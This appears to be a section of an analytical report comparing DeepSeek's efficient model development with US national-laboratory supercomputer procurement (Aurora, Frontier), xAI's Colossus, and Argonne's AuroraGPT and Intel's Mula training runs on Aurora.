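V4-Pro beat at least one private model on several of these tests, and it beat every private model with a reported score on two competitive programming tests. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the frontier in reasoning by three to six months. Of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding at work, 52% would make it their main coding model and another 39% leaned that way, though they were rating their employer's product.

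A lag of three to six months is small given the difference in computation. Training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 50 times as much computation as pretraining V4-Pro, although the Grok 4 figure includes post-training. Training methods in general become perhaps four to five times as efficient each year, which explains only part of the gap. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computation, which is hard to reconcile with V4-Pro's results. It is probably true to some extent both that DeepSeek's methods are unusually good and that following others takes unusually little computation.

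### V4.1 and the frontier in late 2026

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to be cheap to run as an agent, a model that works through long tasks using software tools. Because an agent reads far more text than it writes, V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion parameters per token while reading and 16 billion while writing. The table uses the higher number because a model predicts every token in pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the pretrained model has knowledge, reasoning and coding ability comparable to V4-Pro's at the same stage. If so, within a year DeepSeek cut the computation needed to reach that level by more than half.

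DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash matches private frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks and can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. It concedes that the model trails on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge and on some image tasks. The journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* that the model scored highest in DeepSeek's own comparison on software engineering, cybersecurity and automation, but trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science.

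Outside evidence is more modest. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, found that early independent tests suggested the model performed well for its price but had no clear lead in ability. DeepSeek updated the model on October 17, and The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* says the update brought it closer to frontier models. In Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the updated model scored 45 on an index of ten tests, ranking second among more than 120 large open-weight models, whose median score was 19.

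The same testing only partly supports the model's reputation for being cheap. V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens at quiet times and $1.20 at busy times, less than the $1.68 median for comparable models. But it generated 210 million tokens to complete the index, 50% more than the median model, and ranked only 21st of 43 in cost per task. A low price per token also doesn't prove that the company's own costs are low, because it may accept thin margins to win users.

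A larger model, V4.1-Pro, may be close to launch. On November 8, the technology site 快科技 reported in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) that DeepSeek seemed to be testing it quietly. The evidence was that the service sold as V4-Pro had solved 32 of a developer's 50 test problems, up from 24 for the August version. However, DeepSeek (2026) had announced in September that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from September 14 until V4.1-Pro launched, so the developer may have measured V4.1-Flash instead.

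In late 2026, DeepSeek was near the front among open-weight models and somewhat behind the best private ones. It probably trailed them by months rather than years, consistent with Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models lagged by six or seven months on cyber tasks.

### A laboratory inside a hedge fund

High-Flyer uses AI to trade shares, so it had reasons to buy chips and hire engineers before it had a laboratory. Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 that the fund had gone from one GPU to about 1,000 by 2019 and about 10,000 by 2021. It bought the last batch before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and before ChatGPT led most investors to see that large language models mattered. No committee had to approve a business case for the purchase, which could easily have looked foolish if language models had stopped improving.

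In that interview and another in 2024, Liang described DeepSeek's aim as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He presented the project as basic research driven largely by curiosity, and said the main obstacle was access to chips rather than money. DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates and people early in their careers, nearly all from Chinese universities. It had little hierarchy, and researchers chose their own questions and could use the computing cluster without asking permission. Management added people and chips once an idea looked promising. Multi-head latent attention began as one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months making it work.

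This is Liang's own account, and founders tend to describe their companies favorably. The technical record partly supports it, because DeepSeek has repeatedly changed its models' architecture and published the details.

DeepSeek is becoming a more conventional organization, and "without a commercial aim" describes it less well now, when it sells V4.1, than when it built V3. 刘's article reports that the team behind DeepSeek Harness, the company's agent product, advertised about 150 engineering posts in September 2026 and was also looking for product managers and designers. DeepSeek now charges more at busy times, cuts prices to attract customers and has official commercial partners. However, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang told investors again in May that the goal is general intelligence.

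### Outside money and the state

DeepSeek took its first outside investment in June 2026. It raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Liang put in a controlling share himself, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL led the outside investors.

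DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in a second round in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* identified the investors, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarized the details in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). State investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in June. They included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and a national AI fund that invested a billion yuan in each round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* confirms from official registration records that both telephone companies took part.

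State investors provided about 19% of the money over the two rounds, but they probably own a much smaller share of the company. Before the second round, Chinese media reported a planned valuation of about 500 billion yuan. On those terms, the state's 28.5 billion yuan from October would have bought under 5% of DeepSeek. A stake that small gives the state no control because the founder holds the majority, though Chinese authorities can also influence a company without owning its shares.

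Some of that influence came before the money. Liang attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025. The next month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the parent company was holding their passports. Such restrictions may protect secrets and keep staff from leaving for foreign employers. They could also make it harder to recruit, especially researchers who want to attend conferences or work with colleagues abroad.

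The government's interest in replacing American chips also affects DeepSeek's engineering. The V4 team tested a faster way of handling the model's experts (its specialized subnetworks) on both Huawei's Ascend processors and Nvidia's GPUs. It ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives on ordinary workloads, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered. These tests covered running a model, which demands less of a chip than pretraining one. Outside groups have since post-trained V4 on Huawei chips.

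DeepSeek still wants Nvidia's chips. It doubled its October funding round midway, partly because the high-end chips kept getting more expensive and partly to protect itself in case the AI boom collapses, according to 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

The two rounds raised about $23 billion, a large sum for a laboratory known for spending little. It would pay for only about seven months of Anthropic's computing at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Cheaper methods lower the cost of a given level of capability, but DeepSeek still needs far more chips to reach the frontier and stay there.

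### How much DeepSeek owes to others

DeepSeek built partly on other researchers' work. By the time it trained V3, OpenAI had shown that models of this quality were possible, and researchers at Google, Meta and elsewhere had published many of the components. DeepSeek credits earlier work for the basic mixture-of-experts design and for training a model to predict several tokens ahead. V4.1's method for processing input text efficiently builds on an earlier design called YOCO, and V4 uses Muon, a training algorithm developed by other researchers.

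That makes DeepSeek a follower, but it also added new methods, such as ways to reduce the memory attention uses and to balance work among experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* presents V3 as the first demonstration of 8-bit training in an extremely large model. Many other laboratories could read the same papers in 2024, but few produced a model as good as V3 with so little computation.

The more serious accusation is that DeepSeek trained on its rivals' outputs. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of such distillation, which its terms of service forbid for building a competing model. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, to extract its reasoning and to have it grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges to each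 of two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Outsiders cannot check the account records behind these claims.

DeepSeek answered the earlier accusation in material published with the *Nature* paper on R1. It said that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and electronic books. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek denied deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pretraining. It also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid its o1 model's full reasoning from users, which makes direct copying of it less likely. DeepSeek gave these replies before Anthropic's accusation, so they do not address it.

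If each of the 150,000 exchanges ran to 10,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, or less than 0.005% of V4-Pro's pretraining text. That could not have produced V4, but post-training needs far less data. DeepSeek showed in the R1 paper that about 800,000 well-chosen examples could turn ordinary small models into good reasoners. The exchanges amount to less than a fifth of that number, but they came from one of the best models in the world and could be useful.

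Even if the distillation allegations are true, V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Distillation could have reduced the cost of post-training and the research behind it. DeepSeek's total spending would then be a poor guide for a laboratory without access to rivals' outputs. A government laboratory would probably lack that access, since it could hardly open fraudulent accounts with its own country's companies, though it could try to buy permission to use their outputs.

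### What a state program could copy

DeepSeek is good evidence that a laboratory can be efficient without pursuing profit, but much weaker evidence about governments. The state did not found DeepSeek or set its goals, and it supplied almost none of the company's money until the autumn of 2026, long after V3 and R1 were released.

A public program can copy DeepSeek's methods, which the company has published in detail. DeepSeek has also released its models' parameters, so a national laboratory or university consortium could start from V4.1-Flash and avoid the cost of pretraining. This may well be the cheapest route for a program that only needs a capable model it can run on its own machines, provided it trusts a Chinese model.

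DeepSeek's way of working would be harder to reproduce. Liang could buy 10,000 chips on a hunch, hire whomever he liked and let junior researchers use the cluster without writing a proposal. Public purchasing and hiring rules exist largely to stop officials from spending public money this way. A legislature could exempt a laboratory from some of them, but it would also have to tolerate purchases that turned out badly.

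DeepSeek is also a single case, and it attracts attention because it succeeded. Other wealthy founders may have given young researchers chips and freedom and got little in return, without anyone writing about it. A government that copied DeepSeek's organization could not count on the same results, and would do better to fund several small teams than only one.

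## Buying supercomputers for the US national laboratories

High-Flyer bought its 10,000 GPUs without having to justify the purchase to anyone outside the fund. The US Department of Energy buys large computers for its national laboratories much more slowly, and typically signs a contract four or five years before a machine is due to start running. Congress has to provide the money, the laboratory has to show why it needs the machine, and the manufacturer often has to invent part of it. This process has produced some of the fastest computers in the world, but one of its machines, Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, opened to researchers almost ten years after the department first announced it.

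### Aurora from contract to use

Aurora began as part of a joint purchase by three laboratories. In April 2015 the Department of Energy announced that it would spend $200 million on Aurora and a smaller machine for Argonne, the last part of a $525 million program, according to Route Fifty's *DOE spending $200M on next-gen supercomputer* (2015). Intel, the prime contractor, promised to deliver Aurora in 2018 with a peak speed of 180 petaflops, or 180 million billion operations a second.

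Intel never built that machine. In 2017 it announced a replacement due in 2021, an exascale system that could perform at least a billion billion high-precision operations a second (one exaflop). The Department of Energy (2019) valued the contract for the new design at over $500 million.

The new Aurora depended on Ponte Vecchio, a GPU that Intel was still developing. The GPU combined 47 pieces of silicon and about 100 billion transistors, while Intel's earlier GPUs had been small and low-power. In 2020 Intel's new 7-nanometer manufacturing process fell behind schedule, which delayed Aurora. Barb Helland, who ran the department's computing research program, said some delay was to be expected in contracts signed so far ahead. In 3DTested's *US Government's Aurora Supercomputer Delayed Due to Intel's 7nm Setback*, Helland explained that the department therefore builds spare time and money into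 its project budgets.

The Department of Energy expected Aurora to be delayed by about six months, but the delay lasted years. Installation had begun by October 2021, and Intel announced in June 2023 that it was complete (*Aurora Supercomputer Blade Installation Complete*). Three months earlier, the department's *FY 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023) had already listed Aurora as deployed in 2022. Argonne spent another year and a half testing and tuning the machine before opening it to all researchers in January 2025.

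| | 2015 plan | 2019 plan | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $200m | over $500m | about $500m |
| High-precision speed | 180 petaflops (peak) | 1 exaflop (sustained) | 1.98 exaflops (peak), 1.01 (sustained) |
| Ready | 2018 | 2021 | installed June 2023, open January 2025 |

### Who paid for the overrun

The second plan cost about 2.5 times as much as the first, but its peak speed was 11 times higher. A petaflop of peak speed would have cost $1.1 million in the first machine and cost about $250,000 in the one that Argonne received. Some of that gain came from waiting, because chips improve every year. The extra $300 million bought a much bigger machine, so calling it a cost overrun would be misleading.

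After 2019 the published price stayed at about $500 million, and Intel seems to have borne most of the extra manufacturing cost. In the last quarter of 2021, it took a $300 million charge on its government business. AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings* interpreted this as penalty payments for not finishing Aurora on time, which would amount to a partial refund. But Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told The Next Platform that part of the charge reflected changes to the schedule and specifications and part reflected accounting rules, and that he expected Intel to reverse some of it the following year. Any refund to the government may therefore have been well under $300 million.

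Gelsinger also said that Ponte Vecchio was performing so well that Aurora would comfortably exceed two exaflops. Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025) report in *Aurora* that the machine sustained about half that, 1.012 exaflops, on 9,234 of its 10,624 nodes. Those nodes hold about 55,400 GPUs. In 2021 The Next Platform had expected the whole machine to need slightly more than 54,000. At the measured speed per GPU, 54,000 would have fallen just short of the exaflop Intel had agreed to deliver. Intel ended up supplying 63,744.

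The contract did not protect the government from the cost of the delay. Argonne had to keep its building, power supply and specialists ready while it waited for Aurora, and scientists who had planned to use the machine had to work on smaller computers. Congress gave the department's two leadership computing facilities, at Argonne and Oak Ridge, $430 million for 2023, which covered expenses such as electricity, staff and lease payments; two years of funding at that level would exceed the price of Aurora.

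### Frontier

The Department of Energy bought a second exascale computer, Frontier, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with AMD processors for $600 million. The department's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Justification* (2020) scheduled Frontier's delivery for 2021 or 2022, and Oak Ridge installed it in 2021. By November 2022, a team that used Frontier to simulate a new kind of particle accelerator had won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

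Frontier is also the better machine for simulation. It sustains 1.35 exaflops on 24.6 megawatts, while Aurora sustains 1.01 exaflops on 38.7 megawatts. At the published prices, a sustained exaflop cost about $440 million on Frontier and $490 million on Aurora.

Contractors run both laboratories for the same department, so federal purchasing rules cannot explain most of Aurora's extra delay. The obvious difference is Aurora's supplier, Intel, which was trying to make an unfamiliar product with a manufacturing process that wasn't ready.

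The department had required Frontier's design to differ from Aurora's. This forced scientists to adapt their programs to two kinds of GPU, but it also meant Intel's troubles did not leave the country without an exascale computer. A government that spent its whole AI budget on one machine of a new design would have no backup if that machine ran into similar trouble.

### The steps of a purchase

A purchase on this scale starts with a statement of mission need, in which the department identifies work that its existing computers cannot do. The statement does not name a product, so officials can consider alternatives such as upgrading an old machine. It also gives Congress some assurance that the laboratory isn't buying a faster computer just to have one. Further approvals fix the budget and schedule before the main spending begins.

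The laboratories then publish a request for proposals so that manufacturers compete on price and design. Requests usually specify how fast the machine must run particular scientific programs, because a high score on a standard benchmark is a poor guide to how fast it will run a program that spends most of its time waiting for data. Aurora's target was to run a set of reference programs at least 50 times as fast as earlier 20-petaflop machines did. It met that target in nine of the 11 results that Allen and colleagues give. Aurora trained BERT, an older language model, at 70 times the reference speed, but reached only 42 times on an image-recognition model and 22 times on Nekbone, a fluid-flow program limited by the speed of the GPUs' memory.

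The winning design usually includes chips that do not exist yet, so the department pays for some of the engineering and its scientists help shape the chips. Modeling of the planned Aurora led Intel to choose a CPU that could move more data between the GPUs and the network, and to add fast memory to that CPU. Intel also built the GPU so that a wide range of scientific programs could use its high-precision arithmetic. Joint development gives laboratories hardware that suits them but commits them to a chip that may arrive late.

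After installation, the laboratory runs acceptance tests to check that the machine is fast enough, runs reliably and gives correct answers. The laboratory has most leverage over the manufacturer while some of the payment still depends on passing these tests. Correctness is hard to check because a faulty chip can produce a wrong number without any warning. Argonne still screens Aurora for such errors by running programs that should give exactly the same answer every time. It also runs a random selection of these programs before each user's job.

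Selected scientists get access to a new supercomputer before everyone else. At Aurora, 19 early science projects and 15 teams from a national software program adapted their code while workers were still installing the machine. According to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*, their runs also stress-tested the hardware, and dozens of applications were ready on opening day. Aurora then began supporting more than 70 projects, including simulations of blood circulation and AuroraGPT, an effort to train language models for science.

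This is a sensible way to buy an instrument that hundreds of scientists will share for years. A company that wants to train its own models can skip much of the process because it has one main use for the machine, knows its own software, and can buy chips that are already on sale.

### Colossus in 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did roughly that. In September 2024 Musk announced that Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s in Memphis, was online and had taken 122 days from start to finish. That puts the start in early May, but Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had chosen the site only in June. The count may include planning, or xAI may have settled on Memphis earlier than reported. Either way, it was very fast. xAI says it doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in another 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Colossus would then have reached that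 size around the end of 2024, just before Argonne opened Aurora.

xAI saved time by moving into a vacant Electrolux factory. It also moved ahead of the electricity grid. gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2* describes a fleet of gas turbines at the site that initially had no permits. For the successor, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests may have been a way to get faster approval. A national laboratory could hardly do the same, because federal law generally requires it to study a large project's environmental effects before building. Some of xAI's speed therefore came at the possible expense of its neighbors, and a government might reasonably decide not to copy it.

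Being "online" is also a lower standard than acceptance at a national laboratory. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left a Department of Energy computing center for Microsoft, reports that xAI's first 100,000 GPUs were split among four halls. According to rumor, xAI did not design the halls to work as a single system. Aurora, by contrast, had to run one program across most of its GPUs at once.

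The comparison is also uneven because Aurora's ten years include Intel's development of two successive designs, while Musk's 122 days exclude the years Nvidia spent developing the H100. Counting from the start of installation is fairer, but Aurora still took about 39 months to open, roughly ten times as long as the first stage of Colossus. The hardware was already in place for the last 19 of those months.

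Lockwood argues that government will never catch up because its users are less demanding than paying customers. If Frontier is late, a physicist waits six or twelve months for a record simulation, while AI companies make or lose fortunes over a few months. Lockwood adds that politics limits where a government can build, and that 50 megawatts seems a lot to the government but not to industry. Lockwood's judgment is informed by work on both sides, but it comes from informal notes, not a study. If the argument is right, a state-directed AI program would need a deadline that its sponsors cared about as much as xAI's investors care about theirs.

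### Price per chip and per operation

The government did better on price. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that the hardware in the 200,000-chip Colossus cost $7 billion. The table compares that estimate with Aurora's contract. An exaflop in the table means a billion billion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind most common in AI training.

| | Aurora | Colossus |
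| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | 63,744 | 200,000 |
| Hardware price | about $500m | about $7bn |
| Price per GPU | $7,800 | $35,000 |
| 16-bit speed | 27 exaflops | 200 exaflops |
| Price per 16-bit exaflop | $19m | $35m |

The Department of Energy paid less than a quarter as much per chip as xAI did, and about half as much per unit of AI arithmetic. The true gap in price per unit of arithmetic could be larger, since Aurora's speed comes from measurements of its GPUs and the speed used for Colossus is Nvidia's advertised peak.

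Pilz and colleagues expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the truth in 90% of cases, so a twofold gap could be due to estimation error. Intel may also have sold Aurora at a loss. Adding the $300 million charge to the price brings the cost of a 16-bit exaflop to $30 million, which removes about two-thirds of Aurora's advantage. Another government could not count on finding a supplier so eager to enter the market. However, Pilz and colleagues think public projects often get larger discounts than companies do, so Aurora may not be an isolated case.

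Aurora's price advantage would disappear for a laboratory that can train in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 works twice as fast in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for V3, which lowers the price of Colossus to about $17.5 million per exaflop. Aurora's Intel GPUs support 8-bit integers but not that format.

Climate and fusion simulations often use 64-bit numbers because they repeat their calculations millions of times, and small rounding errors can grow until the result is useless. Fast 64-bit arithmetic was a large part of what the national laboratories were paying for, but an AI company gets little from it because language models tolerate much lower precision.

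The H100 is still good at this. Lockwood estimates that 100,000 of them would sustain 3.8 exaflops on the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, about twice as much per chip as Aurora's GPUs. At half of Colossus's estimated cost, that is about $920 million per exaflop, compared with $490 million for Aurora and $440 million for Frontier. The laboratories paid less for their performance, but they could have gotten similar capabilities from a commercial chip if it had existed when they signed their contracts.

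### The shrinking public share

Governments have bought supercomputers at good prices but have not stayed near the frontier. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, plus 225 older ones. Each machine had to have chips suitable for training AI models and at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The researchers searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable AI models, and estimated costs and power needs where owners had not published them. They calculated growth trends from the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

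Those machines' performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year.

In 2019 governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the dataset. By 2025 they owned about 15%, companies owned about 80%, and the rest had mixed ownership. Public capacity did not shrink, but the fastest public machines became 1.9 times as fast each year, while the fastest company machines became 2.7 times as fast. As a result, the speed of the fastest public machine relative to the fastest company machine halved about every two years.

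The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. The decline is probably real, though, and may be steeper than it appears, because governments publish more about their computers than companies do. A government could also use chips it doesn't own by renting capacity, as Anthropic does with Colossus 2.

The gap between the largest public and private machines has widened since. In March 2025 the fastest known public AI supercomputer, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's speed, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, 25 times as many as El Capitan. Its capital cost was $35.8 billion, about 60 times the price of Frontier. Unless other public machines have grown unusually fast, the public share has probably fallen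 below 15%.

### What a two-year delay costs

If the leading system's performance doubles every nine months, a machine that would have matched the leader on its planned date has this share of the leader's speed after a delay of *d* months:

share = 2^(−d/9)

After 24 months the machine is as fast as its designers intended, but it has only 2^(−2.67), or 16%, of the leader's speed. A buyer who still wanted to match the leader would have to spend 1.9² times the original budget, or $1.8 billion for a project that was meant to cost $500 million.

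A program that needs a fixed amount of computation, and doesn't have to match the leader, loses money in a delay by paying an old price. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar rose by about 32% a year. After two years, $289 million would buy what had cost $500 million, so a buyer stuck with the original design and price would overpay by about $210 million. At Epoch AI's faster rate of 49% a year, the overpayment would be about $275 million. A buyer who can switch to newer chips during the delay avoids much of this loss, as Argonne did when it replaced the 2015 design.

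Researchers also go without the machine for two years. Matching Aurora's 16-bit speed would take about 27,000 H100s. Renting them for two years at $2 an hour each would cost roughly $940 million, nearly twice what Aurora cost. Few laboratories would rent that much, but at that price the lost use may be worth more than the fall in the hardware's value.

Delays matter less in scientific simulation than in AI. The speed of the fastest conventional supercomputer grew by a factor of only about 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, so a machine that arrives two years late still has 48% of the fastest machine's speed. The Department of Energy developed its purchasing process for that slower field, where a long wait for custom hardware could be worthwhile. In AI, the same wait leaves a laboratory far behind before it starts training.

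Buying commercial chips would remove most of the risk that delayed Aurora, but it would give the department less influence over the design. The department has begun buying such chips. Lux, the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD, uses a GPU that AMD also sells to companies, and it entered the world supercomputer ranking at number 14 in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

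## AuroraGPT: training a language model at a national laboratory

Aurora's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 13 times that of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. In 2023 Intel announced that Argonne would use Aurora to train scientific AI models with up to a trillion parameters. The project became known as AuroraGPT.

Thompson (2024), an independent analyst, listed planned model sizes from 7 billion to 2 trillion parameters and a training set of 30 trillion tokens, about two-thirds of them scientific. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, more cautiously describes a "pilot project" on its project page, *AuroraGPT*, to build models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. By 2025, the main model Argonne had documented was AuroraGPT-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

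### Money, people and data

Argonne paid for AuroraGPT with internal research money, according to *AuroraGPT*, a talk by the head of the project's inference group (Thakur, 2025). The money comes from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a federal scheme that lets a national laboratory spend part of its budget on research its own managers choose. Argonne could therefore start without asking Congress for a new program. But the scheme has to support research across the whole laboratory, so it is unlikely to provide the sums that frontier companies spend. Thakur gives no amount, which makes the project's capability per dollar hard to calculate.

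Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, leads the project, which has eight groups: planning, data, pretraining, evaluation, post-training, inference, distribution and communications. *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, a talk on pretraining, has eleven authors (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026). This suggests a small team, though the number of authors is only a rough guide to its size.

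The data group began with Dolma, a public collection of about 2 trillion tokens of general text, and planned to add some 100 million scientific papers. Most of the papers are PDFs, and simple text-extraction software handles their equations and figures poorly. Better software is slower, so Argonne wrote a program that estimates how complicated each document is and chooses a suitable extraction method. The same paper often appears in several collections, and a model tends to memorize text that is repeated in its training data. Argonne's program for removing duplicates ran 270% faster than a standard method at the same accuracy.

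Scientific databases were harder to use because they hold records rather than the text a language model learns from. Filling one template with millions of records produces millions of nearly identical sentences, so the team had a language model write a description of each record. They instructed it to consider every field, stay close to the facts and write for a particular specialist, since a virologist and a geneticist want to know different things about the same virus.

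Much of this could be useful to other laboratories even if AuroraGPT never becomes a strong model. But the project's longest training run did not use Argonne's scientific collection. Foreman and colleagues report that the model was trained on two public collections assembled by the Allen Institute for AI, then on mathematics and code data published by Nvidia. The run therefore could not show whether full scientific papers and structured data improve a model, though finding this out was one of the project's stated purposes.

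### Software for an unfamiliar chip

Most software for training language models is written for Nvidia GPUs, but Aurora uses Intel's. When AuroraGPT began, Argonne found only one pretraining framework, Megatron-DeepSpeed, that worked at scale on Intel's chips and could divide a large model among them. The laboratory then had to maintain its own version of the framework.

Some of the early problems were simple. Before training, software builds an index that determines which pieces of text go into each batch. For 2 trillion tokens, this took about an hour because the code ran on a single device. ALCF's case study *AuroraGPT* reports that Argonne cut the time to two minutes. An hour matters little in a month-long run, but engineers had to wait that long whenever they tested a change at full scale.

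In early 2026 Argonne moved to torchtitan, a newer framework from Meta that is easier to extend but that its developers change constantly. Foreman (2026), who co-leads the pretraining group, reports in the talk *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* that Argonne updated its version 46 times in seven weeks. After each update, engineers ran 50 training steps to check that the results matched earlier ones exactly.

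An error in numerical precision wasted much more computing time. For more than 17,000 training steps, a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, looked reasonable, but its score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, stayed at about 27%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

This happened because the software kept its main copy of the parameters in a 16-bit format. Some parameters, which rescale the signals between layers, start at 1, where the numbers this format can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Each training step should have changed these parameters by about 0.000016, but the computer rounded every change to zero. Most other parameters start near 0.02, where the representable numbers are much closer together, so training did update them and the loss fell. Keeping the main copy in a 32-bit format solved the problem. If each step used about 50 million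 tokens, as in Argonne's two finished runs of a 2-billion-parameter model, the 17,400 faulty steps would have processed about 870 billion tokens.

Faulty nodes (servers with six GPUs each) also stopped at least five production jobs on Aurora in two weeks. Sometimes a job hung, with every chip waiting for the others. Intel's communication library did not enforce the time limit that should have ended such a job, so a hung job could hold hundreds of nodes until its allotted time ran out. Argonne wrote software that kills a job after 30 minutes without output, swaps in a spare node and restarts from a saved state. The software recovered a real run in May 2026. Meta already had automatic recovery two years earlier, when it handled 99% of the failures in its largest Llama 3 run that way.

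### The models in August 2026

The table shows the state of the project's main runs in August 2026, as Foreman reported it. The compute figures come from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule.

| Model | Nodes | Tokens | Share of planned tokens | Computation | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion parameters, old software | 256 | 7.77 trillion | 166% | 9.3 × 10²² FLOP | finished |
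| 2 billion, new software | 256 | 4.67 trillion | 100% | 5.6 × 10²² FLOP | finished |
| 20 billion | 512 | 605 billion | 13% | 7.3 × 10²² FLOP | continuing |
| 20 billion | 256 | 159 billion | 3% | 1.9 × 10²² FLOP | continuing |
| 80 billion | 512 | – | – | – | failed by step 14 |

Training AuroraGPT-7B took 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The largest finished run in the table used about 10% more, so the project had made little progress in scaling up.

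The 20-billion-parameter model scored about 69% on ARC-Easy after about 440 billion tokens, already better than the two 2-billion-parameter runs on the new software. The 80-billion-parameter model failed with three training algorithms, never getting past step 14. One of the failed runs used about 6,100 node-hours. Foreman attributes the failures to 16-bit arithmetic in such a wide model rather than poor tuning, and reports settings that seem stable.

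Post-training on Aurora is also at an early stage. Simini (2026), in *LLM Post-Training*, describes one popular library that works there and says Argonne has only partly adapted torchtitan's tools for reinforcement learning. The exercises in Simini's course use small models from outside Argonne. In one, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba trained for 26 minutes on a single node, and its average reward on arithmetic puzzles rose from 0.23 to 0.71 out of 1. This shows that reinforcement learning works on Aurora, but a model like R1 requires it at a far larger scale.

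### Intel's Mula models

Intel has also trained language models on Aurora, using its own software. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mula models, which follow the designs of open models from the Allen Institute. Intel counts processors in tiles, each of which is half a GPU. Aurora has 127,488 tiles.

The main model, Mula-7B-A1B, is a mixture of experts with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active. Intel trained it on 4 trillion tokens using 3,072 tiles, or 2.4% of the machine. That took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the compute used for AuroraGPT-7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the model scored 47.3%, compared with 50.5% for OLMoE, the model Intel copied. A dense Mula model with the same number of active parameters scored 25.9%, close to the 25%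 expected from guessing.

The gap of about three points probably does not come from a fault in Aurora. OLMoE was trained on 1.3 passes through the same data and Mula on only one, and Intel also changed the batch size and the length of text the model could handle. The two models' scores rose similarly during training. So Aurora can be used to train a sound small model, at least when Intel's own engineers write the software.

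The AuroraGPT team had to write much of its training software. New code for the expert layers and a better way of dividing the optimizer's data among the GPU tiles made training up to 1.71 times as fast. Sending every token to every tile in a group was faster on Aurora than sending each token only to the tiles that held its experts, because Intel's communication library handled the regular pattern more efficiently.

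Intel also trained a model with 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, but stopped at 100 billion tokens because the aim was to test the software. The run took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. In a separate test, Intel increased the number of tiles for this model from 384 to 12,288. With 32 times as many tiles, the system processed text about 29 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of about 90%.

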